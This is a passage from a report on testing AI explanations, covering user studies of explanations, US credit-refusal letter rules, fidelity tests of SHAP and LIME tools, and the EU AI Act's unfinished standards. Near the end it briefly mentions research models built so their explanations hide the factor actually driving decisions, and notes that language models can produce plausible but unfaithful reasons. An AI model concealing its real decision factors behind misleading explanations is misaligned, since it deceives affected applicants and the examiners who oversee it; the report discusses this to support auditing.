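| 750 | Prices a tenth as high | People corrected the error less |
| 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

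Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The effect of the warning supports this. The model also overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, seeing the formula had no significant effect on how far people departed from the model's prediction for this apartment, but people who saw the formula made worse estimates of the actual price.

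These results are a better argument for stating what an explanation is for than for rejecting transparency, though people sometimes use them to argue against it. A refused borrower wants to know what the program will do if she changes something, so a prediction test is close to her real task. A loan officer who has to catch the program's mistakes needs to do more than predict its output. The participants who understood the formula best could have used it to find the error, as the researchers had when they designed the apartment, but understanding it did not prompt them to look.

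The experiments also show the limits of counting features. Two visible features were easier to predict from than eight, as a count would suggest. But people did worst when they could see the eight-feature formula, worse even than those who couldn't see it, although the feature count was the same. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes another study, by Lage and colleagues, in which more complex explanations made users less satisfied. A high count is therefore a reasonable warning that an explanation may be too long, but counting features can't establish that anyone understands it.

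### Substitute tasks and real decisions

Asking people to predict a system's output is a convenient substitute for testing them on real decisions, because the tester always knows the right answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether results from the prediction task carry over to real decisions.

Participants looked at 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was wrong for a quarter of the meals. It explained its judgement with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people who already knew the fat content predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with both types of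 explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this AI after the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this AI after the real task | 37% | 63% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judged the meal correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task did not reveal the most important difference: people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. People happened to prefer the better explanation after the prediction task, but they preferred the worse one after the real task. A company that let its users choose would have ended up with the ingredient lists and more uncorrected errors.

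Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. They found some support for this by accident when they asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made people pay more attention to them. A tester who sits beside a user and asks questions could therefore get a different result from one who leaves the user alone.

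The explanations may still have been useful. People judged 46% of the meals correctly with no AI, 68% with the AI's recommendations alone, and 74% with explanations as well. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 75% of the time, so we can't tell from an overall score whether people used the explanations well or just agreed with the AI.

Studies that include only correct advice have a serious flaw, because an explanation that persuaded people to accept anything would do very well in them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its pilot considered only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. A useful test has to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately.

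### Clinicians and biased models

Researchers have also tested whether explanations protect against bad AI advice in medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) write in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* that regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from a model's errors, but that nobody had shown this worked.

Researchers gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from deliberately biased models. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*,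 gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

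Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased models, and even that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But it is strong evidence that heatmaps don't remove all of the harm, at least for clinicians and models like these.

The heatmaps seem to have accurately shown what the models relied on. On one X-ray, the heatmap for the age-based model highlighted bones instead of the lungs. That should have been a warning, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. So a heatmap could pass every deletion test and still fail to protect a patient. Jabbour and colleagues measured what regulators wanted from the explanations, and a certifier could not have got that result from an accuracy metric or a satisfaction survey.

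Other medical studies find little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review also cites a survey in which 97 clinicians rated another type of heatmap as understandable and trustworthy, but the survey didn't measure whether their diagnoses improved.

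### Fraud analysts and language models

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) partly tested whether explanations have improved since the older experiments and whether experienced users get more out of them. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases about fraud, credit and other risks. They saw either no explanation or attributions from eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they represent a missing feature.

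No version made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The study had 37 participants, so it could have missed a small gain in accuracy. Still, greater confidence without greater accuracy is a bad sign when the job is to check a model, because a confident analyst has less reason to look again.

The researchers also checked whether automatic metrics predicted how clear people found an explanation. One of these metrics was sparsity, a more refined version of counting features:

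$$\text{sparsity ratio} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the attribution. A lower ratio means that fewer features account for most of the total, which should make the explanation easier to understand. The refused applicant's original shares of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 give a ratio of 1.97. With the other reference applicant, her shares are 3, 2.5, 4 and 0, and the ratio falls to 1.70. The second attribution is simpler by this metric, but the metric doesn't measure whether she would understand it any better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that neither sparsity nor faithfulness scores predicted well how clear people said the explanations were.

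Studies with language models are harder because the answer and the explanation often arrive in the same text. Hase and Potts tested whether written reasoning helps to predict a model's answers, but their reader was a second language model, so their results are only indirect evidence about people. In medicine, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied how physicians change their decisions when they have AI assistance (*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*). A hospital can use a trial of assistance to decide whether to buy the product, but to find out what the explanation contributes, researchers also need a group that gets the same answers without reasons, as Jabbour and colleagues had. Ideally they would add a group that gets empty reasons, like those in the pension experiment, since a language model can write fluent but empty reasons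 for almost anything.

### Who has to understand it?

A test result for one audience may not apply to another. Phillips and colleagues note that what people find meaningful depends on their prior knowledge, their role and their purpose, and changes as they gain experience with a system. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations, illustrates this with cars. A mechanic needs to know how a car's parts work, but an explanation of the parts may be useless to a driver, who needs to know how to operate the car.

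Combining the test results of different audiences can hide the fact that one of them did not understand the explanation. Suppose a hospital tests an explanation on 80 engineers and 20 patients, and 95% of the engineers but only 30% of the patients pass a comprehension test. Overall, 82 of the 100 people pass, so the explanation would meet an 80% pass mark even though most patients did not understand it. The result would also depend on how many engineers the hospital had invited, which has nothing to do with the quality of the explanation.

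For audits, Stumpf and her co-authors think the auditor's own understanding of the system matters most, along with accurate and stable explanations. This seems right for checking whether a hiring program is fair, but a certifier can't use its own staff in place of job applicants to test whether applicants understand their rejections.

Researchers often don't test explanations with people at all. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. Suh and colleagues read those 253 papers and found that 128 had tested explanations with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

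The true share is probably much higher. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test, and the search would also have missed papers that mention their participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences that found one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Some explainability papers are about tools for engineers or mathematical properties and may not need a test with the public. But whether the figure is 1% or 20%, most explanation methods available to a company have no published evidence that anybody understands them.

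The tests that do exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used students in place of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for. Many evaluations only asked people whether they thought something was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative.

### The case for testing anyway

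Researchers can measure meaningfulness, and the experiments that discredit satisfaction ratings do so by measuring something better. Buçinca and colleagues counted errors, so they could say that one explanation helped people catch more of them than another. They got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. The main findings about apartment prices also held up in a second experiment with new participants. If the tester names an audience and a task in advance, most of ITI's questions about protocols and sampling become ordinary problems of experimental design.

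Stumpf and colleagues outline such a test for nurses who must decide which patient gets an available intensive-care bed. Each nurse first chooses a patient without help, then sees an AI's ranking, with or without an explanation, and chooses again. The AI is right in 80% of the cases. The tester counts how often nurses follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, so an explanation can't score well just by making nurses more likely to follow the AI.

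This design has a flaw if nurses on the ward would see the ranking before making their own choice. In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula did no measurable harm when people had already written down their own estimates, so a test that asks for an initial choice might miss a harm that occurs in normal use. The certifier would need to show the ranking at the point when nurses would normally see it.

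The bank's letter would be easier to test. A certifier could recruit first-time borrowers, give each the details of a refused application, and randomly assign them the real letter or an empty one. Everyone would then choose from a list the change that would have got the applicant the loan. The certifier could check the answers by running the program. The empty letter is needed because some people will guess correctly from general knowledge about credit.

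The number of people required depends on how small a difference the certifier wants to detect. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of correct answers with the two letters, a standard approximation for the size of each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The certifier needs about 95 people per group to distinguish 60% from 40%, and about 385 per group to distinguish 60% from 50%. These group sizes give the test an 80% chance of detecting each difference, if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level.

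Members of the public are cheap to recruit. Buçinca and colleagues paid $5 for a task that took about ten minutes. At that rate, participant payments would be about $950 for the smaller test and $3,850 for the larger one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid between $1 and $2.50 per person, or roughly $7,300 for all four experiments. These sums leave out the recruitment platform's fees and the salaries of those who design and analyse the test, which would probably cost more than the participants. The payments are still small compared with the millions of dollars that, according to Burt and Hall, lenders feared wasting on an unsuitable technique.

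Specialists are harder to recruit. Jabbour and colleagues ran their survey from April 2022 to January 2023, and a company may well replace its model in less time. Stumpf and her co-authors think that members of the public could play job applicants in an online study, but that hiring managers would be harder to imitate. A company also needs a separate sample for each additional audience and for each type of explanation it wants to compare.

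Software might reduce the cost of repeat tests. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) collected five human ratings for each of 1,050 explanations and trained a program to withhold explanations that people would consider poor. They agree that nobody can compute this side of quality without some human judgements. A bank could use a similar program to pick out doubtful letters between full tests. However, a program trained on people's opinions of explanations will have the same weakness as satisfaction ratings, and might approve the letter about overdue payments and inquiries. To catch that letter, the bank would have to train the program on whether applicants chose the right change.

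## Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give refused applicants their reasons since the 1970s, so consumer lending is a good case for seeing whether explanations are easier to test when their purpose is narrow. The main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the law's detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the notices giving these reasons are meant to make credit decisions transparent and protect applicants against discrimination.

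### What a lender has to tell the applicant

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The rule on refusals, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, requires the written notice either to state specific reasons or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. "You did not reach our minimum score" is too vague, and so is a reference to the lender's internal policy. The official commentary on the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd. If it refused an applicant mainly because of the age of her car, it has to say so in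 the letter. If the program approved her and a loan officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

So explanation accuracy is already a legal duty in US lending. The commentary sets a much lower standard for meaningfulness. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the applicant can't tell whether she has lived at her address for too short or too long a time. The lender also doesn't have to tell her what to change.

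A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose that they used a credit report and to list the main factors that lowered any credit score they relied on. Those factors don't count as reasons for the refusal under ECOA, so a lender can't just copy them into the letter.

### Two permitted letters

Regulation B doesn't prescribe how to choose the principal reasons, but the CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Any method with results "substantially similar" to either is also acceptable.

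These two methods can give the same person different reasons. The invented bank refuses anyone above 6 points. In its program, the approved applicants closest to the limit have 5.5 points, and the only way to get 5.5 is to have both overdue payments and many inquiries. Suppose that one in ten of all applicants has overdue payments, one in ten has many inquiries, and half have a short history together with heavy borrowing. Counting that combination as one factor, the refused applicant compares with the two groups like this:

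| Factor | Her points | Average, just approved | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Many recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Short history with heavy borrowing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With the first method, the bank would tell her about her short history and her credit cards. With the second, it would list overdue payments first and inquiries second, as it did in the letter she got. Only the first letter points her to the one change that would have got her the loan. Both letters seem to satisfy the commentary, although its methods are better suited to a traditional scorecard, where each factor has its own score, than to a program that scores factors in combination.

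### The rules in late 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose models nobody can interpret. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports that the circular reminded lenders that they must "validate the accuracy" of any technique that approximates a complex model to explain it, but did not specify how. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from the checklist in its sample forms if those reasons did not accurately describe why credit was refused.

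The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among nearly 70 documents it revoked that month. In April 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* listed no remaining document with a title about refusals by algorithms. But the circulars only interpreted Regulation B. The commentary's accuracy requirement remained in place in August 2026, and it applies to complex models as much as to simple ones.

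Other parts of the regulation are in dispute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 lawsuit over the CFPB's elimination or narrowing of three of the regulation's protections. Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs. The campaign group Better Markets complained in November that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse people without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

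Colorado will go further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used in refusing them, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). That would help an applicant whose card balance was recorded wrongly, even if the bank's letter never mentioned her cards.

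Lenders therefore must give accurate reasons, but no official test exists for whether they have done so. Burt and Hall made a similar complaint in 2020.

### Nine tools and 3,000 refusals

Blattner and Spiess tried to provide such a test in a study by Stanford researchers and the nonprofit research group FinRegLab. They treated transparency as a means to an end and asked whether each tool gave lenders the information that a particular regulation requires.

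Several questions that remain open for heatmaps have answers for refusal letters. The tester knows which output needs explaining (the refusal), which factors are relevant (those that counted against the applicant) and roughly how many to list (four). The bank's records of other applicants also provide a natural comparison.

The researchers used credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train models that predict serious trouble with credit card debt. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features of a person's credit history. Two complex models used all 652 features. One was a larger neural network, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The researchers counted an applicant as refused if the predicted chance of default was above 10%, and they drew 3,000 refused applicants at random.

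Five companies then named four features behind each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four versions of open-source software they had set up. Six of the nine tools used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values. The other three used LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant.

By *fidelity*, Blattner and Spiess meant how dependably a tool picks out the features that mattered to a prediction, which is close to explanation accuracy. They tested it in two ways:

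- **Neighbours.** Find another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named features. If the model approves the neighbour, something else must have mattered.
- **Changes.** Shift the four features in the applicant's favour and see how far the predicted chance of default falls.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers compared each tool with four features chosen at random. In the second test they also compared it with the features most closely correlated with the ones it had named. The table gives average results for the SHAP tools that picked the four features with the largest shares towards default, and for the LIME tools:

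| | SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: refusals reversed by changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: neighbours approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: refusals reversed by changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These SHAP tools clearly outperformed the LIME tools on the complex models, where the LIME tools were sometimes no better than chance. The two tests gave opposite results on the logistic regression, so "fidelity" is still not quite a single quality, even when the purpose is fixed.

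Two other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their share, whether it pushed towards default or away from it. On the complex models, the averages in the study imply that the model approved about 19% of their neighbours, compared with 4% for the others. This is probably because such a ranking can include features that counted *in favour* of the applicant, which can't be reasons for refusing her. A lender could easily make this mistake with good software, and a test designed around the refusal letter catches it.

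That is a success for measurement, but it has limits. The study can show that one tool beats another, or beats chance, but not that any tool found the true principal reasons. The data provider made the researchers hide the names of some features, so they could not test the next step, in which a lender turns features into the phrases in the letter. With complex models, a lender has to reduce hundreds of features to about four phrases, and a good list of features could still become a misleading letter. No refused applicants read the explanations, so the study doesn't measure meaningfulness either.

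A letter can also score well on fidelity but be of little use to its reader. Suppose that the marks at the invented bank occur independently of one another. The program approves half of the other applicants with overdue payments and many inquiries, and 81% of those with a short history and heavy borrowing. The letter that leaves out her credit cards therefore scores better on the neighbour test. It also scores better on the other test, because removing the marks it names takes 5.5 points off her total, compared with 4 for the alternative letter.

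### From reasons to a way of getting the loan

The researchers tested this separately and called it *usability*. They asked companies for changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. US law doesn't require lenders to suggest such changes, though many people would like refusal letters to include them.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after them |
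|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

One tool got 98% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model, with an average of 235 changes each. Another got everyone approved by the logistic regression with only four, but about half of those changes were bigger or smaller than any in a year of real data. Some of the 3,000 applicants were probably so far from approval that no realistic advice would have helped. Blattner and Spiess also point out that changing features one by one ignores how they change together. For example, someone who pays off a credit card with a personal loan improves one number and worsens another.

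For about 35% of applicants, none of the features behind the refusal appeared in the proposed path to approval. A certifier grading refusal letters would have to decide whether the letter is meant to explain the refusal or to show the applicant how to get approved, because a tool that is good at one may be bad at the other.

### When methods name different reasons

The main evidence against relying on any of these tools comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One of them had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

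The interviewees did not care much whether the numbers matched, since LIME and SHAP calculate different things. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and in which direction each one pushed. Krishna and colleagues turned this into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

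The bank's two permitted letters each list two marks, with none in common, so their feature agreement is 0. Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if its rank, its sign, or both also match. The last two measures compare how the explanations order any set of features the user cares about. One uses a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

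They applied six explanation methods to eight models. Two of the datasets were tables, one of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each and one of criminal defendants with seven. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data than on the defendant data, and at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top features. But LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top features on photographs divided into large regions, so disagreement isn't inevitable.

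Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. The bank's two letters are both true, and they differ because they compare the applicant with different people. Krishna's participants had no better basis than personal taste for choosing between explanations, but lenders can use the fidelity tests, which could rule out most of the LIME results on complex models, for example.

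The tools that pass the tests still disagree with each other. Blattner and Spiess measured *consistency* by counting how many of the four features two tools had in common. The best SHAP tools shared 2.4 on average for the logistic regression but only 1.8 for the complex models. LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

Good tools disagree partly because they name different but related features, such as 30-day mortgage arrears and 60-day arrears. Blattner and Spiess argue that most of the disagreement disappears once one allows for this, but the evidence only partly supports them. The features that the best tools named for complex models were much more strongly correlated than random pairs. However, sorting features into 14 categories, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, only raised the overlap from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four. It reached 3.1 when they used just four categories based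 on the type of loan, but with so few categories, even poor tools will often match. Two careful lenders with the same model could still send an applicant noticeably different letters.

There is little sign that the problem has eased since. In 2026 Moshkovitz and colleagues still reported contradictions between popular explanation methods on credit data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and lets the developer control how much disagreement remains. This could spare lenders some awkward choices, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

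*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews with 20 finance professionals, who treated legal compliance as a precondition for using an AI system at all. It also describes financial institutions experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into ordinary prose, and warns that the result may be plausible without being faithful. This adds another step that can go wrong for lenders. The FinRegLab tests cover only the list of features, so they would not catch a mistake in the prose.

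### What an outside examiner needs

The discussion so far assumes that the lender is honest. But researchers such as Slack and colleagues have built models whose explanations hide the factor that drives their decisions. An examiner who sees only a bank's letters, or only the output of the bank's own explanation software, cannot rule out that the bank is using such a model.

The examiner would first need the records of real applications, with the decision and the reasons the bank sent in each case. The neighbour test needs only these records, and it would show whether people with the same stated reasons were getting different decisions. The examiner would also need to run new cases through the whole decision process, including any fixed rules around the model. Rerunning a sample of old applications would help confirm that the bank really used this system. Finally, someone has to check how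 the bank turns features into phrases.

Even accurate reasons don't establish that a decision was lawful. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter that cites "rental history" might be true and still not reveal that the bank turns down far more applicants from one ethnic group. To find this out, the examiner has to compare outcomes between groups, which requires data on race that the records may not contain. Blattner and Spiess estimated race from names and locations. They also mention a proposal to run a model on invented populations of applicants before a lender uses it, so that regulators can look for unequal results without relying on an explanation.

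A government bank examiner can demand most of this access, but a private certifier would have to negotiate it with the bank paying for the certificate.

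## The European AI Act and its unfinished standards

In the European Union, the bank that refused the applicant would come under the AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, along with recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring program is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both.

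The rules for programs like the bank's were due to take effect in August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027, largely because the technical standards that are meant to fill in their details are late. The EU is now waiting, as ITI had urged NIST to do, but for different reasons.

### Three duties to explain

Three articles of the Act deal with explanations or something close to them:

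| Article | Who has the duty | Audience | What the audience should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" |
| 14 | Provider | The person who oversees the system | The means to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or override it |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected by a decision | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

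Article 13 is about meaningfulness for a professional audience. The provider must supply instructions, which must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to give information that helps explain its outputs. A provider whose system has no such ability may therefore have little to describe.

Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, such as heatmaps or lists of factors, as an example of what might help an overseer. It also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. The clinicians who followed biased models despite seeing heatmaps had this problem, so a tool that meets the Article's provision on interpretation may do little to make overseers aware of automation bias.

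Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right to a meaningful explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and she thinks it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank would have to tell her the program's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the US rules on credit refusals, Article 86 doesn't expressly require the explanation to be accurate, although a court could easily decide that a false explanation isn't meaningful.

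The EU's Court of Justice has already ruled on a similar refusal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. An Austrian phone company had denied a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that a complex formula would not be a good enough explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If judges take the same view of Article 86, the bank's letter should probably mention the applicant's credit cards.

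None of the three articles specifies a metric, a test procedure or a pass mark. Article 15 does require providers to declare their system's decision accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. A bank will therefore be able to look up how often its program's predictions are right, but the Act doesn't require a figure for how often the explanations are right.

### How a standard becomes evidence

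This vagueness is partly deliberate. EU product laws usually set out aims and leave the technical details to standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their joint AI committee drafts each standard, national standards bodies collect public comments and vote, and the Commission checks the result. The standard becomes a harmonised standard if the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

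A provider whose system follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A provider may ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that its system meets those requirements. For most companies, following the standard will be cheaper and safer.

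The presumption is especially important because most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. A company that sells software for credit scoring, hiring or marking exams runs an internal check and signs a declaration, and no outside body has to examine the system first. Biometric systems such as face recognition need an outside assessment if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through the procedure for that product, which often involves an outside body.

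If the transparency standard required providers only to include an interpretation tool and document how it works, a provider could add one of the LIME tools that did no better than chance on complex credit models, describe it correctly in the manual, and be presumed to comply. A regulator could still rebut the presumption, but it would first have to notice the problem, probably after the bank had sent out thousands of letters.

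Standards for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have not even been drafted. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the service keeps up to date. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. A bank that used a reasoning model to assess applications would still have to follow the high-risk rules, but nobody has asked a standards body to decide which faithfulness tests for written reasoning the model should pass.

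### A transparency standard without a public draft

The standard closest to the Act's explanation duties is the draft European standard prEN 18229, *AI trustworthiness framework*. The committee has reorganised it at least twice. According to the Serbian standards institute ISS, part 1 originally covered logging (the automatic recording of what a system does), transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that transparency and human oversight had moved to a joint part 3 by March 2026. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate parts, all still under development.

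| Part | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Went out for public comment on 28 May |
| 2 | Transparency | No public draft yet; German edition planned for January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German comment period ran from 7 August to 7 October |

The date for part 1 comes from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, and Danish Standards took comments on that part until 20 August. The dates for the other two come from DIN, the German standards body. In November, DIN's project page for part 2, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still had "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its summary was about transparency.

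It is therefore unclear whether the transparency part will require anyone to measure explanations. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces the public description of the part's scope, which is "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems". The description mentions neither explanations nor metrics, but a summary this short would probably omit them even if the draft covered them at length. People outside the process can't check, because ongoing projects are confidential, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

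This secrecy is harder to defend for a harmonised standard than for an ordinary one, because EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the matter. She wrote to the Commission to ask whether it had legal means to make the standards bodies more open, and how it would handle requests for documents. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

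The human oversight part is further along. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), contains two relevant clauses. One covers the interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools, including training material for overseers. The other has a subclause called "Testing for automation bias". If the final standard makes that test compulsory, providers may have to run experiments like those on meals and X-rays, in which researchers counted how often people accepted wrong advice. That would be an advance, because it would measure what an explanation is supposed to achieve for an overseer.

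But the clause on automation bias, including the test, takes up less than a page of the draft. That is probably too little space for a full procedure, which would need rules for choosing participants, a set share of wrong advice to show them, and a pass mark. More likely, each provider will design its own test. The results would then be difficult to compare, and a provider could choose an easy test. Such a test would also involve only overseers, so it would not establish whether refused applicants understand their letters.

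### Explanations that leave out the real reason

There is already an international document on the explainability and interpretability of AI, *ISO/IEC TS 6254*, which ISO and the IEC published in September 2025. It is a technical specification rather than a full international standard, and in its abstract ISO/IEC (2025) call it "guidance" on methods that "can be used" to meet people's objectives. Such guidance may help engineers choose methods, but a company can't be certified as having met it, because certification needs requirements that a product can fail.

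It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act either, so following it brings no presumption of conformity. Companies may still cite it to regulators. The introduction to the March 2025 public draft lists approaches that organisations can use to comply with legal requirements.

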